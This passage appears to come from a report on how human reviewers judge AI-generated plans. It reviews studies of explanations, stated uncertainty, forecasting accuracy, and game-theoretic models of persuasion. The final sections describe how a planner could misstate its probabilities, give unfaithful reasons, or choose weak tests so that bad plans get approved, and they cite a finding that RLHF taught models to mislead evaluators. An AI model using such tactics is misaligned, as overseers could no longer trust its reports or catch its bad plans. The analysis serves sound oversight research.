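In Palod and colleagues' results, reasoning traces and one-sided explanations both widened the gap between acceptance of right answers and acceptance of wrong ones. These results don't support their conclusion that both are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations improve discrimination. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones, so its gap is as large as that of the two-sided explanation. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8.

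The last column gives what the researchers call "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. With the one-sided explanation it is 58.0 / (58.0 + 74.0), or 43.9%. With the answer alone it is 54.2 / (54.2 + 60.4), or 47.3%, the highest of the five. The researchers nevertheless write in the introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. False trust fell with the one-sided explanation even though people accepted more wrong answers, because their acceptance of right answers rose proportionally more. The false acceptance rate is therefore a better measure for anyone mainly concerned with stopping bad plans.

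By that standard, the two-sided explanation did best and the one-sided explanation worst. With the penalties used earlier, 5 for accepting a wrong answer and 1 for rejecting a right one, the total penalty for 50 right and 50 wrong answers would be about 133 with the two-sided explanation, 148 with the trace, 155 with the answer alone and 158 with the one-sided explanation. Rejecting every answer would give a penalty of 50, so none of the explanations made these reviewers worth consulting under these penalties.

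The statistical evidence for any of these differences is thin. The researchers compared every other condition with the two-sided explanation, using a model that allows for differences between people and between problems. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided explanation (95% interval 1.11 to 2.70, p = 0.017). Showing the answer alone lowered overall accuracy (p = 0.032) but did not significantly change how often people accepted wrong answers (p = 0.156). The two significant results come from a set of 12 tests on people's verdicts, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests. For both results, the paper's simpler comparison of the two groups gives an interval that includes zero.

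Palod and colleagues report no test of their main comparison, between an ordinary, one-sided explanation and no explanation. A rough calculation from their percentages, treating every verdict as independent, suggests that the one-sided explanation could have changed the rate of false acceptances by anything from a 10-point decrease to an 18-point increase. The study is therefore weak evidence that explanations make people accept more wrong answers, and somewhat better evidence that people accept fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones.

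The two-sided explanation did better partly because it made people stricter. Compared with the one-sided version, it reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11.1 points, but it also reduced acceptance of right answers by 6.3 points. One of the paper's examples suggests why. The AI had correctly evaluated an integral, and the reasons against its answer were mostly possible slips, such as a sign error. The AI had made none of them, but a reader who couldn't do the integral couldn't tell. The two-sided text could also be twice as long, with up to 250 words for each side, so some of the difference may come from the extra reading.

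The most helpful format also depended on what people already knew. On problems that participants said they couldn't solve, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone, 51.2% with the one-sided explanation, 56.7% with the two-sided one and 58.9% with the trace. On problems whose answer they said they knew at once, accuracy was highest with the answer alone (80.0%) and lowest with the two-sided explanation (61.5%). The researchers report no statistical tests for this breakdown, but it fits the idea that explanations most help people who can't do the work themselves, and that raising doubts may confuse those who can.

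Participants' ratings were a poor guide to whether an explanation had helped them judge an answer correctly. After each verdict, they said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found the one-sided explanation helpful in 83.0% of cases and the actual trace in only 56.5%, even though a separate model had written the one-sided explanation after the AI answered. People had accepted 86.7% of the answers when they called the trace helpful and only 35.6% when they called it unhelpful, but their verdicts were correct less often in the helpful cases (55.8%) than in the unhelpful ones (66.7%). Since the question came after the verdict, some people may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion. A planner that learned to give explanations its reviewers rated as helpful would not necessarily help them judge its plans.

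### Plausible explanations of wrong answers

The mathematical explanations in that study argued from one step to the next and didn't describe causes in the world. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, the experiment with 308 people described earlier, used factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers asked a language model to justify both the right and the wrong answers, so both kinds of explanation came from the same process.

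| What the AI's response contained | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

The negative gaps come from the choice of questions. In a pilot, fewer than half of the people who tried them without help got them right, so the wrong answer usually seemed more natural. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, as in the exam study, but the difference was not significant.

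The problem is clearer in the ratings than in the verdicts. When participants rated how well a response justified its answer on a scale of 1 to 7, explained right answers averaged 5.52 and explained wrong answers 5.51. Explanations raised average confidence even in wrong answers, from 4.92 to 5.47. Participants wanted to ask the AI a follow-up question after 65.3% of wrong answers that came without an explanation or sources, but after only 27.6% of those with an explanation.

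That last result is worrying for plan review. In the Washington case, a satisfying explanation of by-products and disinfection could have made a reviewer less likely to ask what else the chlorine was doing.

Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, undoing much of the sources' benefit. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. People who choose to open sources may be more careful anyway, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the sources.

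Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, including the one about Brazil, which gave populations of 213 million for the country and 430 million for the continent but put Brazil's share at more than two thirds. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had self-contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those that had consistent ones. But looking for contradictions protects reviewers only from careless mistakes, because a false causal explanation can be consistent. A better planner will also probably contradict itself less often.

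### Neutral and persuasive wording

If explanations work partly by persuasion, more persuasive ones might do more damage. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Half predicted whether a high-school student would pass a class, using details such as study time, absences and parents' education. The other half predicted whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw predictions from the language model GPT-4o, which were right about 67% to 69% of the time for students and 72% to 76% for incomes.

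Participants saw the model's prediction either alone or with one of three explanations. The researchers had asked GPT-4o for a neutral explanation, a persuasive one and an extremely persuasive one. The text appeared word by word to discourage skipping. After each of 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

Before collecting any data, Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and lower their accuracy. But accuracy didn't differ detectably between the four conditions (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often with some explanations, but the increase was clearly significant only for the neutral ones (p = 0.03). It was borderline for moderately persuasive text, and extremely persuasive text was no more effective. Its exaggerated language may have put people off, and they also took longer to answer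 after reading it.

In an exploratory analysis, people who were shown the prediction alone followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference to some extent. Explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones, and in some cases more. Unlike the exam study's results, this suggests that explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis beforehand, so the result is tentative and needs another experiment to test it.

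The explanations gave participants no new facts, because everyone could see the same details in a table. The explanations could only connect those details to the prediction, for example by presenting regular study as a reason to expect a pass, so the experiment is a good test of what a story adds by itself. Banning sales talk from a planner's explanations wouldn't solve the problem, since a plain, reasonable account increased reliance at least as much as an emphatic one.

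Researchers had seen this pattern before language models wrote the explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested people on tasks where they and the AI were about equally accurate. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. Adding explanations made no significant difference. That average covers many kinds of explanation, though, and a few studies have found clear benefits. Marusich and colleagues mention one from 2024 in which explanations improved art festival visitors' decisions in a mushroom-picking task.

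### Giving reasons that counter the reviewer's bias

Explanations may help more if they are adapted to the mistake the reader is likely to make. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, studied people with university degrees who answered science questions and doctors who diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI's advice and confidence, and could change their answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated how much they trusted the AI.

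Trust strongly predicted whether doctors who disagreed with the AI switched to its diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, they switched 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the AI was right, they refused to switch 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The same supporting explanation could therefore help one reviewer and harm another.

Srinivasan and Thomason had the AI give reasons for its advice when a participant's trust was low, and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and raised decision accuracy by up to 20%. These are the best results across several settings, and the groups were small, with 30 people per condition for the science questions and 20 doctors per condition for the diagnoses. Still, the result is evidence against the view that explanations can only push people towards acceptance.

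Using the method for plan review would take care, because it relied on participants reporting their trust after every problem, and the researchers could not estimate trust accurately enough from behaviour alone. Someone would also have to decide when a reviewer trusts the planner too much. A separate system or the reviewer's employer should make that decision, because a planner trying to get its plans approved would have an incentive to keep giving supporting arguments.

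### Causal explanations that improved prediction

The best evidence for causal explanations comes from work on StarCraft II, a computer strategy game about building and using armies. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) presents a way for a program that had learned to play the game to explain its moves. The method starts with a diagram in which each point is a variable and each arrow shows that one variable affects another when the program takes a particular action. For example, building a supply depot increases the number of depots, which affects the size of the army, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the program destroys.

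People draw the arrows by hand, and the program fits an equation to each one while it learns to play. Each equation predicts how much the action changes the next variable. To answer "Why did you do that?", the method follows the arrows from the action to the goal. If the chain is long, it keeps only the first and last links.

The method also answers "Why not do something else?" by simulating the alternative and reporting only what differs. Suppose the program has one supply depot, its equations give three as the recommended number, and a user asks why it built a depot and not a barracks. It would answer that it needs more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

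Madumal and colleagues had 120 people watch the program play, read explanations of its moves and predict what it would do next. Mueller and colleagues had recommended such prediction tasks for studying how well people understand an AI system. Participants who read the causal explanations predicted better than those who read either of two simpler kinds, and found their explanations more satisfying. The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes both differences as significant. The causal explanations improved people's understanding but had no significant effect on their trust in the program, the reverse of what the studies of wrong answers would lead one to fear.

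As in the earlier experiment on contrastive explanations, though, people predicted the program's moves but did not judge whether they were good. Someone could learn from these explanations that the program always builds depots when it has few, and predict its behaviour perfectly, without noticing that this strategy loses games. To measure whether the explanations helped people tell good play from bad, the researchers would have needed a second program that played badly and gave equally fluent reasons.

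A follow-up by the same group, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), points out another limitation. The equations describe how the game works, not how the program chooses its moves, so the explanations give reasons why a move would be good, which may not be the program's reasons for making it. This matters less to a plan reviewer than to an engineer debugging the program, because the reviewer mainly wants to know whether the plan will work.

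The follow-up also examined how people explain such a program's moves in their own words. Participants often mentioned later actions that a move would make possible. One wrote that the program wanted barracks "so that it can then train soldiers". The researchers therefore added a prediction of a later action to their explanations. This matches how people naturally think about plans, but each added event may not happen, which makes the whole prediction less likely, and the conjunction experiments suggest that readers could find it more likely.

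The hand-drawn arrows are a bigger obstacle to using the method on real plans. In StarCraft II, people who know the rules can draw a good diagram. In 2000, a diagram of Washington's water system would have had an arrow from the switch to chloramine to lower by-products, but no direct arrow from the disinfectant to the lead crust in the pipes. The method's answer to "Why not keep using chlorine?" would have been that chloramine produces fewer by-products. That answer is true, and the equation behind it could have fitted the measurements well. But the method fits equations only to arrows that someone has already drawn, so more data on by-products would not have added the missing arrow.

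## Whether stating uncertainty helps the reviewer

A planner can't explain a cause of failure it has overlooked, but it can still state that the plan might fail. If it gives the plan a 70% chance of success, the reviewer can weigh that number against the penalty for each kind of mistake. With the 5-to-1 penalties used earlier, the reviewer should accept a plan only if the chance that it is good is above 5 in 6 (about 83%). A reviewer who trusts the 70% figure should therefore reject this plan, and can work that out without knowing the subject, but it is harder to know whether to trust the figure.

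### Two calibrated planners

The usual test of stated uncertainty is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of a system that assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of 100 events, about 70 of which should happen if the system is calibrated. A planner can pass this test and still not help a reviewer choose between plans.

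Suppose two planners each propose 300 plans, of which 210 are good. Planner A gives every plan a 70% chance. Planner B gives 95% to 200 plans, of which 190 are good, and 20% to the other 100, of which 20 are good. Both are perfectly calibrated. A reviewer who accepts only plans with more than a 5 in 6 chance would get these results:

| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Plans accepted | 0 | 200 |
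| Good plans rejected | 210 | 20 |
| Bad plans accepted | 0 | 10 |
| Total penalty | 210 | 70 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.085 |

The Brier score in the last row measures the accuracy of probabilities. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the plan turns out good and 0 if it turns out bad, so lower is better. A formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows where the difference between the planners comes from:

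Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the calibration error, which is zero for both planners. Uncertainty depends only on how many plans are good, and here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Resolution measures how far the success rate in each group of plans lies from the overall rate. Planner A puts all its plans in one group, so its resolution is zero. For planner B, it is

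⅔ × (0.95 − 0.70)² + ⅓ × (0.20 − 0.70)² = 0.125,

which brings the score down to 0.085.

Resolution is also harder to repair than calibration. Suppose a planner C sorts plans exactly as B does but writes 60% where B writes 95%, and 50% where B writes 20%. Its numbers are badly wrong, but a reviewer with good records would eventually learn that "60%" means a very safe plan. Planner A's numbers would not help the reviewer tell its plans apart, however many records the reviewer kept.

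*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds a similar gap in how language models answer factual questions. They can often estimate their average error rate well but are much worse at identifying which answers are wrong. A common measure of the second ability is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the paper reports values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic questions. Planner B would score about 0.90. In one of the paper's examples, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers means also withholding more than half of its correct ones.

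### How well AI systems forecast real events

The best current systems seem closer to planner A than to planner B. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tested eight models on 287 yes-or-no questions about events after July 1, 2026, such as central bank decisions, drug approvals and film openings. The models could search only news and web pages published before that date. The researchers already knew the outcomes, so they could score the forecasts at once.

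OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best accuracy and a calibration error of 0.058, so its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 6 percentage points on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was nearly as accurate, but its calibration error was 0.110. By a rough calculation, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an error of about 0.05 on so few questions, so Astra's calibration may be very good.

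Astra's ability to separate events that happen from those that don't was more modest. Its Brier score was about 0.173. A constant forecast of 62%, the share of answers that were "yes", would have scored 0.236. Astra improved on that constant forecast by about 27%, whereas planner B improves on planner A by 60%.

This is still a large advance on earlier models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.161 to 0.183 for GPT-4o and two other older models, compared with 0.084 for the combined forecast of a human community on the same questions. Events that those models put at about 50% usually happened less often than that. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested several Claude models from 2025 on prediction-market questions without search. On events after the models' training data ended, Claude Opus had a small calibration error (0.012 in Murphy's formula)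 but a resolution of only 0.034. In the newer test by Wang and colleagues, six of the eight models scored close to the market price on the 54 questions that had one on the betting site Polymarket.

Searching helped every model overall, but it couldn't correct a mistake everyone had made. The models gave probabilities of 72% to 99% that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. It took $43.1 million. Published industry forecasts were well above $56.6 million, and the models that found a few lower ones treated them as unlikely extremes. A planner in 2000 that searched the literature on chloramine and lead would probably have been overconfident in the same way.

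Forecasting the effects of a plan may also be harder than forecasting public events. Thousands of people write about scheduled events such as earnings reports and interest-rate decisions beforehand, but few write about what a particular change would do to one city's pipes. The planner's record is also harder to score, because nobody learns whether a rejected plan would have worked. A reviewer can check the planner's calibration only on approved plans, and even that check is reliable only if the planner reports its real estimates and doesn't raise them to win approval.

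### One number, several numbers or a list

A single probability for the whole plan is easy to compare with a threshold, but it depends on what the planner counts as success. If the planner's goal is to lower disinfection by-products and the reviewer also cares about phosphorus in the sewage, "95% likely to succeed" covers only the by-products. Separate probabilities for each effect avoid this problem, because the reviewer can decide which effects matter.

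Giving each claim its own probability can also show which claims are worth checking. In the factory example, the 480-minute survey was barely worth doing when the claim about the power supply had a 5% chance of being false. If the planner put that chance at 1%, the survey would save only about 100 minutes, so the reviewer should skip it. At 20%, it would save more than 2,000 minutes.

A planner can list the assumptions it hasn't tested even when it can't imagine how they might fail. The Washington planners would probably have given a low probability of lead trouble, since they knew of no direct mechanism for it. But they did know that they had run no pipe-loop study. Writing "We have not tested the new water in old lead pipes" would have pointed the reviewer to the right experiment. The list has to be selective, though, because every plan leaves an enormous number of things untested.

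Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three levels of detail in showing uncertainty in an experiment with 192 people. Participants answered eight difficult medical questions using prepared AI responses, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw a single percentage for the whole response, a third saw a diagram of the supporting and opposing arguments with a percentage on each, and a fourth saw the response with its less certain words shaded red. Participants could search the web or open links to check the response.

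None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often. The single percentage and the diagram didn't, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also did less checking of their own, and seemed to rely on the AI's uncertainty scores instead. This is a danger when a plan gives separate probabilities, because the reviewer may assume that "lead stays low: 90%" has already been checked.

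The researchers deliberately didn't select responses with good uncertainty scores, because current models often sound sure when they are wrong. The experiment therefore can't rule out that better probabilities would have helped. The three displays (a bar, a diagram and shading) also looked very different, so the results may partly reflect their design.

### Explanations compared with probabilities

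Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, compared the two kinds of help on two tasks. In the visual task, people saw a grid of shapes with one panel missing and chose the panel that completed the pattern. The other task used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. Each participant answered ten questions with one kind of help, and the AI was right on six of them. Each condition had 20 people.

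| Task | What came with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Agreement when the AI was right | AI errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | AI-written explanation | 57.0% | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual | Probability of each option | 60.5% | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logical | Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logical | AI-written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logical | Expert-written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
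| Logical | Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The last column shows how often participants chose the right answer when the AI's answer was wrong. This is a stricter measure than refusing a bad plan, because someone who rejected the AI's answer but picked another wrong one gets no credit.

On the visual task, participants corrected 13 of the AI's 80 errors when the interface showed explanations and 30 of 80 when it showed probabilities. The abstract had described the interfaces with probabilities as significantly better for correcting errors. The revised paper of August 2026 reports p = .055 for the direct comparison, just above the usual threshold, so the difference is suggestive but not established.

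The revision also describes a more serious problem with the comparison. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the explanations and the accompanying answers, while a program built for this kind of puzzle produced the probabilities. The researchers chose ten puzzles separately for each condition so that six of the ten answers would be right in both. Some of the difference may therefore come from errors being easier to spot in one set of puzzles.

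A smaller study of the same visual task avoids this problem by testing each person in successive stages. The 27 participants got 37.0% of the puzzles right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either text or a map highlighting parts of the image. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

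On the logical task, AI-written explanations did much better than everything else, and participants accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the form of the task, since readers can follow a verbal argument about a verbal problem but have to translate a verbal description of shapes back into a picture. Plans usually come as text, so this result is encouraging for written explanations. But a plan's success depends on facts outside the document, while an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. The prompt also asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about each of the four answer choices, so readers could compare the recommended answer with the others.

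The quality of the probabilities may explain the different results as much as the form of the task does. In the visual task, the program spread its probabilities across the options, and they tracked its accuracy fairly well. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether or not it was right. Readers can't use such probabilities to find errors, and in this experiment people who saw them did no better than people who saw only the answer. Nobody had calibrated the probabilities in either task. A fair test of stated uncertainty would need a system whose probabilities are known to distinguish its good answers from its bad ones.

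Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the answers in the visual task would have been if a simple rule had used the probabilities. The rule took the AI's answer when the leading option was more than 10 percentage points ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. The rule corrected fewer AI errors than the participants had, 25 against 30, but it followed the AI on 114 of its 120 right answers, while the participants had followed it on 91. In plan review, accepting a bad plan may do far more harm than rejecting a good one, so catching fewer errors in exchange for accepting more right answers could be a poor trade.

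### Uncertainty in words

Planners can also express doubt in ordinary language, and readers respond strongly to it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" shows how imprecise such phrases are. People relied on an answer 68% of the time even when it began "I would answer it's", which makes no claim to be sure.

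Using the first person also seems to matter. Villavicencio and colleagues summarise a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, in which people relied less on a language model when it was wrong if it opened with that phrase. An impersonal statement that there was some uncertainty worked less well. Later work has linked verbal uncertainty to changes in trust, agreement and task performance, according to the short review in *U-Lens* (2026).

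A cautious phrase helps reviewers tell good plans from bad ones only if the planner uses it more often for its bad plans. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how well a model's explanations convey its uncertainty to readers. They asked GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o multiple-choice or trivia questions and measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned internally to possible answers. People then read the model's explanation, without seeing those probabilities, and estimated the chance that its answer was right.

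The researchers measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence and the reader's estimate match the model's accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. With ordinary explanations, both gaps were substantial, and readers overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

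The choice of questions partly explains the overestimation. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so difficult ones were more common than usual and the models got only 50% to 63% right, which readers had no reason to expect. The discrimination gap is harder to explain this way, because it concerns which answers readers believed.

In a second set of experiments with 179 people, the explanations came in three lengths and opened with low, medium or high confidence. Both gaps narrowed when the opening matched the model's internal confidence. The model had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but its usual prose didn't convey it. A planner could likewise state its probability at the start of a short explanation, although this would help only as far as the planner's confidence is higher for good plans than for bad ones.

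### When reviewers stop answering "I don't know"

Sometimes a reviewer should withhold approval because they can't judge the plan. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that access to an AI's answer almost stopped people from withholding judgment. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI nearly always got wrong, so people had little to gain by deferring to it.

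| Study | Participants | AI advice | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | On request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | On request | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | On request | 17% (21% with money at stake) | 1% (2%) |
| 3 | 843 | On request | 32% (41%) | 2% (8%) |
| 4 | 853 | Shown automatically | 35% (39%) | 1% (7%) |

When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with AI answered only 9.2% correctly. Some people with AI must therefore have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. In the one study that measured confidence, people's average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with AI.

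When participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for declining, they asked for the AI's advice less often and got more answers right, but still rarely declined. Using the rates from Study 3, a person would lose an average of about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it, compared with nothing for declining every question.

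Study 4 comes closest to plan review, because a reviewer can't avoid seeing what the planner recommends. But a person who doesn't know the colour of a turtle has nothing to write until the AI supplies an answer, whereas a reviewer can always choose between yes and no. The AI in the study was also almost always wrong, and Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people decline as rarely when it is usually right. If they do, some of that reliance would be sensible, but it would still let through the occasional bad plan.

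The experiments didn't vary how sure the AI sounded, so they can't show whether people would say "I don't know" again if the AI admitted doubt. The reactions to "I'm not sure, maybe it's" suggest that they might. But a planner will usually submit plans that it expects to work, so it will seldom have an honest reason to sound that doubtful. It may be justifiably confident in a plan overall even though one important assumption is untested.

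An organisation could decide beforehand which gaps in knowledge block approval. A water utility, for example, might require a trial in old lead pipes before any change of disinfectant, however confident the planner is. The review form could also include "can't judge" as a third verdict that holds the plan until someone gets the missing information. The reviewer would then have a reason to withhold approval even if a confident explanation had removed their doubts.

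## Whether the planner's stated reasons and predictions can be relied on

A stated probability helps a reviewer only if it is the planner's real estimate. A planner that writes 90% but believes the chance is 60% misleads the reviewer. Its explanation can also mislead if it is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't give the considerations that produced the plan. For example, a planner might cite delivery times when it simply picked the first supplier on a list. The agent that carries out the plan may also depart from it, for example by skipping a safety test in the approved schedule. These failures can occur separately, so the agent may skip the test even if the planner gave its real estimates and reasons.

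### How a truthful planner can get bad plans approved

A planner can get bad plans approved without lying, even when the reviewer reasons perfectly and knows what the planner wants. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. The numbers in that example apply directly to plans.

Suppose 30 of every 100 plans are good, and both the planner and the reviewer know this. The reviewer considers approving a bad plan and rejecting a good one equally bad, so it approves a plan if the chance that the plan is good is at least 50%. With no other information, it rejects all 100 plans and is right about 70 of them. The planner wants every plan approved. Before it knows which plans are good, it chooses a test for them, and it must then report every result truthfully.

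A perfect test would get 30 plans approved. The planner does better with a weaker one:

P(pass given good) = 1 and P(pass given bad) = 3/7.

All 30 good plans pass, and so do 30 of the 70 bad ones. A plan that passes therefore has a 30/60 = 50% chance of being good, which is just enough for the reviewer to approve it. The reviewer approves the 60 plans that pass and rejects the 40 that fail. It is right about 30 good plans and 40 bad ones, for a total of 70 correct verdicts, the same as with no test.

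The reviewer gains nothing because an approved plan is as likely to be bad as good. If a plan that passed the test had a 55% chance of being good, the planner could loosen the test slightly and get more approvals. The gap between the acceptance rates is a misleading measure of the reviewer's gain. It has grown from 0 to 57 percentage points, because the reviewer now accepts all the good plans and 43% of the bad ones, but accepting those bad plans exactly cancels the benefit of accepting the good ones.

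In Washington, such a test might have been a pipe trial too short to show that some of the plans would eventually release lead, and every sentence of the trial report could still be true.

A stricter standard limits how many plans the planner can get approved. If a share p of the plans is good and the reviewer approves only plans with at least a probability t of being good, the best test for the planner gets a share p/t of the plans approved. With the 5 in 6 threshold used earlier, that is 36 plans, of which 6 are bad. A reviewer who really does mind bad approvals five times as much as rejected good plans still does no better than by rejecting everything, since 6 bad approvals are as bad for them as 30 rejected good plans. But a reviewer who minds both mistakes equally, and still commits to the 5 in 6 standard beforehand, would get 94 verdicts right instead of 70. The commitment has to be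 binding, because the reviewer will be tempted to approve a plan with a 60% chance of being good. The stricter standard also fails if no available test is precise enough to meet it, because the reviewer then rejects the good plans too.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the planner can't distort or hide a result and that the reviewer knows how often bad plans pass. A real reviewer who overestimates the test would do worse than the reviewer in their model. A LessWrong post, also called *Bayesian persuasion*, applies the model to persuasive AI. One commenter there objects that listing the possible states of the world is practically impossible in most cases, but "good" and "bad" may be enough to judge one plan. The assumption that the planner chooses a rule in advance is more realistic than it looks, since training largely settles how an AI will describe its plans before it sees any particular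 one.

### Claims that anyone could make and facts that the reviewer can check

Economists call the planner's statements cheap talk when the planner can write whatever it likes and the reviewer can check none of it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that an informed speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can still convey some information, but only coarsely, in effect by reporting which of several ranges the truth lies in.

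Suppose the right budget for a project is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $100 million. The planner knows the figure but would like $10 million more. If the reviewer believed exact figures, the planner would overstate each one by $10 million. The planner can credibly report only whether the figure is below or above $30 million, and the reviewer then grants the average of that range, $15 million or $65 million. A planner whose project needs exactly $30 million would like $40 million, which is equally far from both budgets. Planners who need less therefore prefer $15 million and those who need more prefer $65 million, so neither group gains by misreporting. With this difference in interests, a report that used three or more ranges would not be believable.

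According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when planner and reviewer want the same thing, but the planner's statements carry no information when their interests are directly opposed. A planner that wants every plan approved is close to the opposed case. If "95% likely to succeed" won approval and "40%" didn't, it would write 95% on every plan. A reviewer who understood this would ignore the number and, if only 30 plans in 100 were good, reject them all. The planner would therefore do better if it could commit itself to telling the truth.

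Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, analysed speakers who can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. Suppose every plan has gone through a trial that measures lead, and the reviewer knows this. A planner with the best possible result will show it. The reviewer can then infer that any planner who shows nothing got a worse result, so a planner with the second-best result should show it too, to avoid being grouped with planners who did worse. The same reasoning applies to each lower result until only the worst is left, and the reviewer can infer that one even if the planner withholds it.

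The table applies all three models to the same 100 plans, with a reviewer who approves at 50%. In the last row, the planner has conclusive evidence about every plan.

| What the planner can do | Plans approved | Bad plans approved | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make any claim, with nothing to check it against | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Choose a test in advance and report the result truthfully | 60 | 30 | 70 |
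| Withhold evidence but not falsify it | 30 | 0 | 100 |

This is a strong reason to require checkable facts, but the reviewer can hold silence against the planner only if they know the evidence exists. Suppose 80 of 100 plans are good, and the planner has tested half of the good ones and half of the bad ones. It reports the 40 good results and hides the 10 bad ones. The reviewer can't tell a hidden failure from a test that was never run. Since 40 of the 60 plans without a reported result are good, the reviewer approves all 60, including 10 that the planner knows are bad.

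An organisation can fix this by making certain tests compulsory, such as the trial in old lead pipes suggested earlier, and counting a missing result as a failure. It should also require planners to register each trial beforehand, because otherwise a planner could run ten and submit only the best. However, these rules don't cover tests that nobody thought to make compulsory.

### Training for approval and scoring for accuracy

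AI planners may misstate their expectations without any calculation of this kind, because of how developers train them. Many language models learn partly from people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and those ratings reflect what convinced the raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that on reading questions and programming problems, this training made models better at convincing people who had limited time to check, but no better at the tasks. People accepted more wrong answers as a result. Those models are old now, but Tulu 3.1's training towards preferred responses had a similar effect.

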